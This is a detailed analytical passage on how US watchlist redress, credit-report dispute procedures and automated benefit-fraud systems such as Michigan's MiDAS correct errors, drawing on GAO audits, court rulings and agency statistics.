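In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the No Fly criteria, and the Center reviewed every record on the No Fly List against it. The list shrank from 71,872 records to 34,230 by the time the review ended in January 2007. The Center recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List, which allows people to fly after extra screening, and found that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. Ordinary additions and deletions continued during the review, so these figures do not add up.

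The auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no inaccuracies. The sample is small, but the contrast with the routine checks is plausible given how analysts did those checks. Some inspected all the documents behind a record, while others relied on a summary. The analysts had only a few days' training before working alone, and nobody regularly evaluated their work.

The review changed the status of more than a third of the No Fly records without waiting for anyone to complain. Some of these 27,000 listings may have been reasonable under an earlier reading of the criteria, in which case officials had misunderstood the rule rather than made a separate mistake about each person. Under the secrecy policy of the time, the people affected would not have learned that they had been on the list or that they had come off it.

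### What the early complaints turned up

The Center set up a redress office in 2005. By February 2007 it had received 438 complaints and closed 388. The auditors read 20 of the files, again chosen by judgment, and found that staff had followed their procedures and reached appropriate results in all of them.

Of the watchlist records connected with complaints, 45% needed to be changed or removed. This is not 45% of all complaints, because many came from people who only resembled someone on the list. The published summary does not separate removals from corrections to details such as a date of birth, and some changes coincided with updates already under way. The Center's privacy officer acknowledged that the rate might indicate weaknesses in how agencies nominated people and passed on new information.

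The Center took 67 days on average to finish its part of a redress review. Some of the delay came from the Center and some from slow replies by the agencies that had nominated the person for the watchlist. Even after a decision, the State Department and the border agency did not promptly update their records of earlier encounters.

### Redress outcomes from 2021 to 2023

Agencies have kept much of the later evidence secret. For example, the public version of the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* (2009) redacts some information about transport security. The most useful recent figures come from *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It is the public version of a restricted report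 from that March.

US persons sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. The vast majority had nothing to do with the watchlist, and some came from travellers whom screeners had picked at random. GAO identified 289 that did concern it, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share of the 289 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change to watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
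| Removal from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken identity | 21 | 7% |
| Downgrade, such as from the No Fly List to a less restrictive list | 9 | 3% |

The 21 people in the mistaken-identity row were never on the watchlist. Of the 268 who were, about a third were removed and another 3% were moved to a less restrictive part of the list.

GAO gives three reasons why a person might be on the watchlist without good cause. The evidence against them may turn out to be false, officials may have put an innocent traveller's details in a suspect's record, or circumstances may have changed, for instance if the person has broken off contact with a suspect. In the last case the original listing may have been correct. GAO does not divide the 88 removals among these reasons, so its figures do not show how many people had been misclassified from the start.

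The rules allow some people to be listed even though nobody suspects them of terrorism. GAO describes a category of "watchlist exceptions" for people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist. Citizens in this category may be refused quicker airport screening, and permanent residents may face closer immigration checks.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that monitors counterterrorism programs, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. It counted about 6,000 Americans among the more than one million people listed, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The 268 applicants were therefore less than 5% of the Americans listed. We cannot apply their removal rate to the rest, because people who travel often and complain may differ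 from the others.

### Whether applicants' answers made a difference

In nearly all of the 97 removals and downgrades, the government told the applicant nothing about the evidence. The applicant filled in a form, and officials looked at the file again. Only people on the No Fly List can then ask for reasons, and nine did in the period GAO studied. One got a downgrade, and the other eight were still waiting at the end of September 2023. One person appealed to the TSA Administrator, the third stage, and stayed on the list. The Oversight Board reported that no third-stage review had led to a removal or a downgrade.

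So at most one of the 97 changes followed a request for reasons. GAO's figures do not show how many people gave up after the first stage, because GAO did not publish how many of the 268 were on the No Fly List and so had the right to continue.

Nine cases, most of which had no result yet, are too few to show that the right to reply is worthless. The first stage also removes the weakest listings, so those who continue have files that still look convincing to officials. Some of them, such as Saad bin Khalid, receive too little information to answer, though Tarhuni received enough to clear himself.

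The two kinds of review also catch different mistakes. An official who rereads a file may notice that an informant has since been discredited, or that the file contains somebody else's passport details, but will not find an innocent explanation that nobody recorded. Only the applicant can supply that. However, the published figures contain little evidence that the right to reply has corrected such mistakes.

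The first-stage results also raise doubts about the Center's routine reviews. The Center is supposed to review every US person's entry twice a year, so most of the 88 people who came off the watchlist should already have had a recent review. They may have been removed because new information had arrived since then, or because officials look harder when somebody has complained, much as they did during the No Fly review of 2006. GAO recommended that the Center start monitoring whether it completes these reviews on time.

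Under an informal policy that GAO describes, when the Center learns that a person with a watchlist-related inquiry has also sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any information that might affect the listing, and it may then remove the person. This may help explain why several plaintiffs came off the No Fly List while their cases were pending, although it does not rule out other motives. There is no comparable overall deadline for people who only apply to DHS TRIP, and Khalid waited more than two years for his summary.

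Other routes to redress are less effective. Agencies usually respond to a Freedom of Information Act request by neither confirming nor denying that records exist. Members of Congress can inquire on a constituent's behalf, but the inquiry ends up in the same redress process. An inspector general can investigate a complaint and recommend policy changes, but cannot change the complainant's status.

### Mistaken identity and how agencies fix it

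When a name appears to match the watchlist, the officer or screener contacts the Center, whose staff check whether this is the person listed. Between December 2003 and May 2007 the Center documented more than 99,000 such encounters. In 53.4% of them the person was the one on the watchlist, and in 43.4% it was somebody else. Staff could not settle the remaining 3.2% and passed them to the FBI.

About 43,000 of these encounters therefore involved the wrong person. That number is tiny compared with the roughly 270 million people agencies screened each month in early 2007, but it is a large share of the encounters, as is usual in a search for rare targets.

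The Oversight Board's January 2025 report put the share at 40%, according to Just Security. That is only slightly lower, and the two figures may not cover the same mix of encounters, so the difference is not good evidence of progress. Records of police stops are also incomplete. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) found that officers at 12 of the 26 law enforcement agencies it interviewed about this did not consistently report possible matches to the Center. GAO chose these agencies from four states with many encounters, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

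A misidentified traveller cannot solve the problem by coming off the watchlist, since they were never on it. The agencies instead record an exception for that traveller, and GAO describes two ways of doing so:

- At airports, the traveller first applies to DHS TRIP. If it finds a mistaken identity, the TSA puts the traveller on its Cleared List. The traveller may also receive a seven-digit redress control number to enter when buying airline tickets, which lets the TSA distinguish them from the listed person. Travellers on the Cleared List who enter the number correctly should no longer face delays caused by the false match.
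- At the border, the Center tells Customs and Border Protection that it has stopped the wrong person. The agency then creates an override record, an instruction not to send that traveller for further inspection because of the same match.

The border method is better designed because the encounter itself can lead to a correction. The airport method depends on the traveller knowing about DHS TRIP, applying, and remembering a number for every booking. Neither method changes the matching rule, so the next person with a similar name will have the same trouble. GAO describes no equivalent for traffic stops, where officers may have to contact the Center each time.

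Few misidentified people seem to reach the redress system. Only 21 US persons did in the 22 months GAO examined. The Center may settle many other cases within minutes, and many of the people involved may be foreigners, whom GAO did not count. But some Americans probably put up with repeated delays without learning the cause. In 2007 the auditors urged the Center to set goals for reducing misidentification and to review the records behind frequent encounters before anyone complained. The Center agreed to do both.

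### Recommendations and what agencies have done about them

The Center agreed with all 18 recommendations in the 2007 audit. One called for the Center and its partner agencies to set time limits for handling complaints. The Center replied that an agreement was awaiting signatures.

In 2025 GAO was still recommending overall time limits for redress, including for people on the No Fly List who had asked why they were on it. It also told the Center to reword its requests to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified database behind much of the watchlist. The new wording would ask for an answer or a progress report by the due date.

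GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, four of which it left out of the public report because agencies considered them sensitive. Several concern the quality of the listings:

- The National Counterterrorism Center should review its nominations of US persons every year.
- It should set time limits for removing or changing their records in its own database.
- The Screening Center should check a person's watchlist status when they appeal against a decision that used the watchlist, such as the refusal of a transport worker's credential. Saadiq Long faced problems with two such credentials.

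The agencies that commented agreed with every recommendation addressed to them. By August 2025 they had carried out one of the 24, which called for the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to monitor whether it answers redress inquiries on time. The other 23 were still open five months after the restricted report, which is not long for changes that need several agencies to agree. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said work was under way to make redress faster and more accountable. In January 2026 GAO added three recommendations about how the FBI trains and communicates with police, and the FBI accepted them.

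The Oversight Board went further on disclosure. According to Just Security, it recommended telling Americans whether they are on the Selectee List if they file a complaint after repeated extra screening. It also asked the government to consider letting lawyers with security clearance see classified evidence on their clients' behalf. On accuracy, it proposed regular reviews of the records and a test of whether "substantive mitigating information", which probably means evidence in the listed person's favour, makes the watchlist more reliable.

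Critics of the watchlist wrote Just Security's article, having already called for reform in a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. They object that the Board did not examine complaints about the effect on Muslim travellers or ask for measures of whether the watchlist is useful. They also point out that DHS TRIP deals only with travel, although people have alleged other harms from being listed, such as frozen bank accounts. The Board's proposals would help most with the problem that GAO's figures leave open, because more applicants would learn enough to respond.

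The Board can now do little to press for them. President Trump dismissed its Democratic members days after it published the report. By April 2026 it had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), although its staff were still producing reports.

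## Credit reports and the statutory right to dispute an error

A US bank that refuses someone a loan because of a credit report must tell them so, and they can then read the report and dispute what is in it. People on the terrorist watchlist, by contrast, may never learn that they are on it. The loan applicant's rights come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which applies to private companies, whereas the Constitution generally does not.

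Banks, card issuers and debt collectors send details of people's debts and payments to three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The bureaus sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers, and nobody can opt out. A statistical formula turns the report into a credit score, which predicts how likely the person is to repay. The Fair Credit Reporting Act works best for mistaken entries in the report and offers much less to people who think the prediction is wrong.

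### The steps of a dispute

The first step is a notice, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) testimony to the Senate. Anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a credit report must send a notice explaining that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau must send a dispute to the company that supplied the information within five business days of receiving the dispute, along with everything relevant that the consumer has sent. The bureau must also consider the consumer's evidence itself and finish a free, "reasonable" reinvestigation within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information during those 30 days.

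A credit bureau must correct or delete a disputed entry if it finds the entry inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it, and must tell whoever supplied the entry. The consumer therefore does not have to prove the mistake. By contrast, an unproven suspicion can keep a person on the No Fly List for years.

The bureau then sends the consumer the result and a revised report. If the consumer asks, it must also explain how it checked the entry and whom it contacted. It may restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that the information is complete and accurate, and it must tell the consumer within five business days of doing so. Consumers whose dispute fails can add a short statement of their side to the file, and later reports must note that they dispute the entry.

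The Act also requires the bureau, if the consumer asks, to tell recent recipients of the report about a deletion. This covers reports sent in the past six months, or the past two years for those used in employment. The bureaus must also run an automated system through which suppliers can report corrections to the other nationwide bureaus.

The dispute procedure corrects the record but does not require the lender to reconsider its refusal. The consumer has to reapply, and if the loan was for a house, somebody else may have bought it by then.

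### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Sergio Ramirez was trying to buy a car when he discovered that his credit report linked him to a government sanctions list. TransUnion sold lenders an alert that compared people's names with a Treasury Department list of individuals barred from certain transactions, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) explains. If the names matched, the report described the person as a "potential match". TransUnion compared only names, so the alert could flag anyone who shared a name with a suspected terrorist. The alert used no machine learning, and comparing birth dates could have ruled out many of the matches.

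Ramirez had trouble getting a car loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday because the alert worried him, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021). He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, who had alerts in their files. They argued that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to keep misleading alerts out of their files. The Ninth Circuit approved damages of about $40 million, or roughly $4,900 each.

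In June 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* limited that claim to the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors. There was no evidence that it had sent out the reports of the other 6,332.

A federal court can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete harm, and a breach of a statute does not count as one by itself. The majority therefore looked for a similar harm that courts had traditionally recognised. Telling a lender that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation. But defamation requires publication, which means that someone other than the victim must receive the statement, and JD Supra notes that the majority rejected the 6,332 claims for this reason. Those people had faced a risk that a lender would see the alert, but no lender had seen it.

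The justices split five to four. Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021) calls the alignment unusual, because the conservative Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent and the three liberal justices joined it.

The ruling is easier to defend as a rule about compensation than as a way of preventing errors. It is hard to say what loss the 6,332 people should have been paid for. But TransUnion had used the same crude method on everyone, and whose reports were sent out depended on who happened to apply for something. By excluding 77% of the class, the Court reduced what a company stands to lose by leaving a bad matching rule in place until it hurts someone. Circulation entitled the 1,853 to damages under the Act, although in *Paul v. Davis* circulating a harmful label was not enough for a constitutional claim.

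### How often credit reports are wrong

The best-known study of credit report accuracy dates from 2012. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* describes how the FTC, which Congress had told to find out how reliable the reports were, recruited 1,001 volunteers. Each volunteer reviewed reports from all three bureaus with a member of the study team and disputed any error that might matter. The FTC had the scoring company FICO rescore the reports, and compared them before and after the disputes.

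Of all the volunteers, 26% disputed a potentially important error. Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013) reports that 21% got a report changed. About half of those who filed disputes saw their credit score change, according to insideARM's *FTC Testifies on Credit Reporting Accuracy*, which works out to about 13% of all the volunteers. For 5% of the volunteers, the error was serious enough that they might have been paying more for loans or insurance.

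The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, emphasises that the figure was "just" 5%. That is a reasonable measure of how many people might have been paying more because of an error, but it understates how many had errors that could hurt them, because a landlord or employer may read the report itself and object to an entry that barely affects the score.

The 21% figure could be too high or too low. Some of the changed entries may have been accurate, since bureaus must delete whatever a supplier fails to verify. Some of the unchanged entries were probably wrong. In a follow-up study, the FTC found that most participants with an unresolved dispute still believed their report contained an error. The volunteers also had help that ordinary consumers lack, so their disputes probably succeeded more often than usual. The follow-up was the last study in the series, and its figures are now old.

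### Complaints in 2025

Recent statistics count complaints rather than errors. Consumers can complain about a credit bureau to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It forwards each complaint to the company, which has up to 60 days to give a final answer.

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, up from roughly 150,000 in 2019. About 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus, but far fewer people complained, because someone with the same wrong debt in three files can complain about all three bureaus. Companies reported fixing something in 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints they received, and closed 51% with only an explanation. They returned most of the rest without addressing the problem raised, for example because they suspected fraud.

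Disputes that people send straight to the bureaus are harder to study, because the bureaus do not publish the results. ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per entry. Nobody can investigate a contested debt in that time, so computers must have handled most of the work. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since hired more staff, but would not say how many.

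### Taking the supplier's word

A bureau can deal with a dispute cheaply by asking the supplier whether the entry is right. But the supplier will confirm the mistake if it checks the same faulty record that caused it.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her credit reports. It had lowered her credit score by about 85 points and hindered her move to a home more accessible for her disabled father. Sheppard disputed the entry twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, but they did not address her documents. In December 2025 she sent a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her.

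Sheppard sued in January 2026. TransUnion settled soon after ProPublica published her story, but Equifax and Experian were still contesting the case when ProPublica followed up that spring. Her evidence was strong and the error was easy to check, so the procedure should have worked for her.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) criticised credit bureaus for "shoddy investigation practices", and in 2025 many people told it that bureaus had accepted the information supplier's word without a thorough review. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process. Among other things, it promised not to rely on faulty information from creditors and not to dismiss repeated disputes automatically.

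The bureaus also seem to learn little about which suppliers make mistakes. The CFPB asks them to report whether their first investigation of a dispute found a supplier error. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), only Equifax recorded any such errors in the period studied.

Deleted entries can come back, despite the Act's safeguards. In 2025 a growing number of people complained to the CFPB about unfamiliar debts appearing or reappearing on their reports. The certificate the Act requires is a weak check because it comes from the supplier of the disputed information. A debt may also pass to a new collector and return under that collector's name, so the bureau may not recognise it.

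Deletion can also hurt consumers. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly removed his mortgage history and refused to restore it. He had made payments for ten years, but lenders told him his credit history was too short to refinance his home or car.

### Mass-filed and baseless disputes

The bureaus reply that many disputes and complaints are not genuine. Credit repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Experian argued in 2025 that the vast majority of recent CFPB complaints were illegitimate, and the CFPB now largely agrees. It blames credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file on people's behalf, and says the volume of complaints delays help for people with real errors.

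The Act itself encourages some mass filing of disputes. A bureau must delete an entry that it cannot verify in time, which spares honest consumers from having to prove a mistake. However, a person with an accurate but damaging record may also gain by disputing everything and hoping that a supplier fails to answer. AI makes the dispute letters easier to write.

Bureaus may end a reinvestigation if they reasonably judge a dispute frivolous, but they must give reasons and say what information is missing. Frivolous disputes can be difficult to distinguish from legitimate ones. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found the bureaus' filters for third-party complaints so broad that they also rejected legitimate ones. Sheppard's postcard looks like a false positive of this kind, in addition to the misclassification she was trying to correct.

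The bureaus' records also suggest they apply different tests. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of those returns. People often complain about all three bureaus at once, so one bureau is unlikely to have attracted nearly all the fraud. However, the other two may have put such complaints in a different category.

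### Federal enforcement in 2026

The CFPB has pulled back sharply since Russell Vought, a White House official, became its acting director in February 2025. It has frozen investigations and tried to dismiss most of its staff, though a lawsuit has blocked some of the cuts. It dropped one case against TransUnion and never filed another, approved in 2024, over how the company handled disputes. A suit accusing Experian of mishandling disputes, which the company denies, was filed just before the change of administration and was still active in March 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), expected no new CFPB rules or enforcement that year except those involving the companies that supply the data.

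ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had fallen by about half by October 2025. Equifax, which was bound by its January settlement, showed no similar decline. This suggests, though not conclusively, that enforcement makes a difference. The CFPB says that companies have used different definitions of relief, and that the three bureaus together reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Different definitions could explain why Experian's rate is lower than Equifax's, but they would explain the drop in Experian's rate only if it had also changed how it classified its responses.

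The CFPB has also made it harder to complain. On 4 February 2026 it added notices telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureau first. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, objected that people now had to agree to "legally dubious" statements before complaining. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* points out that one of the notices largely follows a trade group's proposal. In June the CFPB said it might let bureaus send back complaints from people who had not filed a dispute.

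The order has some basis in the Act, which requires bureaus to review complaints forwarded by the CFPB only if the consumer appears to have already used the dispute procedure. But the bureaus' records are a poor way to check this. About 90% of the people who complained of inaccuracies or failed investigations said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. By mid-2025, Equifax was confirming this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the consumers'. Under the proposed rule, the same person could have a complaint accepted by one bureau and returned by another.

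In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what went wrong, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. This will make such problems harder for outsiders to spot.

Much of the enforcement now falls to state attorneys general and private lawsuits. The FTC can still sue, but it has no power to inspect the bureaus routinely. The largest recent private case concerns Equifax, which sent out wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a coding error. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, reports a $100 million settlement covering about 4 million people, an average of $25 each before legal fees. KIRO 7, in *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), reports that the settlement was still a proposal in October and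 that Equifax denies wrongdoing.

The dispute procedure would probably not have caught this error. A borrower who checked their report could have found every entry correct, because the fault was in the software that calculated the score. The Act lets people dispute the information in their file, whereas European rulings have begun to treat the credit score itself as a decision people can challenge.

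## Michigan's automated fraud accusations and US rulings on benefit algorithms

For almost two years, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on faulty software rules to accuse people of fraud, fine them and take the money from their wages. The agency began using the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013 and stopped using it to decide fraud cases in August 2015. MiDAS cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

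MiDAS applied "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency drew up and a contractor coded. It used no machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the main federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020).

### From a data mismatch to seized wages

Some investigations began when a former employer objected to a claim, for instance by saying that the worker had quit. Others began when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with the wages employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the software spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder's dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January, finds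 a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she had no work.

This probably happened to Khadija Cole. The agency told her that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, and demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824.

After flagging a claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud" or say what had raised suspicion. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". It then asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers:

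- People who chose "I needed the money", or who answered that somebody else had filed or certified the claim, had committed fraud.
- People who chose one of four innocent explanations, such as reporting net pay instead of gross, had to repay the benefits but had not committed fraud.
- People who chose "Other" left the automatic process.

People could not answer that they had been eligible. The system also treated anyone who did not reply in time as having committed fraud, and the US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings arose this way.

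A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to offer fewer innocent answers on its form. CSG also recommended stating plainly that the inquiry concerned fraud, saying how much money was at stake, and having an examiner review the computer's recommendations. The agency wrote a form full of incriminating answers but left out the clearer wording, and it let the computer close many cases without an examiner's review.

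The completed questionnaire had to reach the agency within ten calendar days of the mailing date, although Judge Lawson records a limit of 14 days for people who corresponded on paper. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of the people it sent questionnaires to had long since stopped claiming benefits. It sent letters to the address on file, or posted them to the person's online benefits account and sent an email without saying what the letters were about. Thousands of letters came back undeliverable. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by phone in December 2014, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

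MiDAS usually made its fraud findings at night and then sent three letters. One explained why the person had been ineligible, another accused them of intentionally misleading the agency without saying how, and the last demanded money. The person had 30 days to appeal. State auditors found that staff left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letters unanswered.

The penalty was up to four times the benefits, plus interest of 1% a month. Most states charged penalties of 10% to 15%. Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If people did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then garnish their wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk between May 2014 and July 2016. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake, which MiDAS had no way of distinguishing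 from a lie.

### How many of the findings were wrong

The agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
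| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The total of about 44,000 reversals comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Accounts of MiDAS more often cite a higher error rate, 93%. The Associated Press (2017) traced that figure to an earlier stage of the state's review, in which officials overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings. The Sixth Circuit, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), credited it to the state auditor instead. The 85% rate is the better estimate because it covers more cases.

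Both figures measure wrong accusations of fraud, not wrong demands for repayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Some may also have cheated without leaving enough proof. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaging wages over a quarter, a method the Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency therefore reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. In another 15%, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new.

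These results are unusually informative about redress because they cover the people who did not appeal, whose cases nobody had checked in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about one in fourteen, and on their own would have left roughly 44,000 wrong findings in place.

Those who did appeal usually won. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the appealed fraud findings, according to FOX 17. The other 92% included cases that judges had sent back to the agency or changed only in part, so not all were exonerations. Winning could also take a long time. Northern Express reports that one woman, Martin, needed a year and a half to clear herself and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

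The 44% reversal rate in the table suggests that adding a person is not enough to prevent wrong findings. Staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that failing to respond meant fraud. The agency says in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that trained staff have decided every fraud case since August 2015 and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

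### Cahoo and the right to a hearing before the penalty

An earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement that suspended collection and required the state to review its automatic findings. In March 2017, Cahoo and others sued individual officials and the contractors for damages, because the Constitution largely shields states from damages claims in federal court.

The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. They argued that no court had ruled on a system like MiDAS. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, rejected this argument in 2019. The judges observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and said that the right to a hearing before losing benefits, which dated back to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, still applied when officials bought new technology.

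Judge Lawson then refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because whether someone had received notice would have to be decided separately for each person. The evidence was mixed even for the named plaintiffs. Cahoo said she had not known about the accusation, but somebody had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

In another ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), Judge Lawson held that the questionnaire was unconstitutionally vague. It mentioned a "question of eligibility" and the agency's "available information" without describing that information, so an honest person could not answer it. Applying the Mathews test, he found that people who needed the money for food and rent had a great deal at stake, while the agency gained little by concealing its reasons. Adding a basic reason to a form letter would have cost the agency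 almost nothing.

The Sixth Circuit reversed his decision on immunity by two votes to one in June 2023, when only four plaintiffs and two officials remained in that part of the case. The agency had accused all four after their payments ended, so none had lost benefits they were still receiving. It sent them notices and collected money from them months or years later. Chief Judge Sutton wrote that no earlier case had clearly condemned such notices in these circumstances. He did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, though he agreed that a computer should not make findings about a person's intent.

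Batchelder replied that the harm occurred when the agency declared the women guilty and imposed the penalty, so an appeal afterwards came too late. Sutton's distinction has some force, since an accusation with 30 days to contest it is less drastic than an immediate loss of income. But the 30 days give little protection to people who never receive the notice. The majority accepted that the agency's handling of returned mail might be unlawful, but nobody had shown that these two officials were responsible for it. That left the plaintiffs with no remedy against the officials for the handling of returned mail, which was the most damaging failure.

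### Bauserman and compensation from the state

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He followed the required procedure and protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June while the protest was still pending. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

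Bauserman wanted compensation as well as a refund. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates the Michigan constitution. They cannot sue if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied, because the ordinary benefits appeal could cancel the debt but could not compensate someone for an unlawful seizure.

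Justice Viviano objected in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to damages. He also thought the majority's test gave lawmakers no guidance, since a remedy would count as adequate only if judges would have designed it the same way. The majority answered that a right without a remedy is merely a voluntary obligation. Its argument is more persuasive here than it might be elsewhere, because Bauserman had used the remedy the legislature provided and the agency had seized his refund anyway.

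The courts' view of when the harm occurred also helped Bauserman and hurt Cahoo. The Michigan court had ruled in 2019 that the harm occurs when the state takes the property, so Bauserman had met the six-month deadline for suing. The Sixth Circuit dated the harm in much the same way, but in Cahoo's case this meant that the notices had come before the harm and so counted in the officials' favour.

By January 2017 the agency had repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people, and that August it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In October 2022, more than seven years after the agency took Bauserman's money, the state agreed to pay $20 million in compensation, separate from the refunds, to settle his class action.

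### Idaho's budget formula and Houston's teacher scores

States also use formulas to decide how much help people get. Idaho's Medicaid program paid for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. It assessed each person's needs and used the answers in a formula to set an annual budget. Around 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new figure without explaining the drop. The state initially treated the formula as a trade secret.

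In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order in 2015 that barred Idaho from cutting people's benefit budgets without adequate notice. A person who knows only that their budget has shrunk cannot tell whether their assessed needs have changed, a clerk has entered a wrong answer or the state has altered the formula. In 2016 the district court held that the formula itself was unlawfully arbitrary. Its designers had to discard most of the records they started with because so many contained errors.

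Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also refused to correct mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everybody and might alter other teachers' scores.

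Judge Stephen Smith ruled in 2017 that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He drew on an older case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers knew exactly what the government accused them of, but they could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. Houston's teachers likewise could not verify their scores. Smith added that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss people. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

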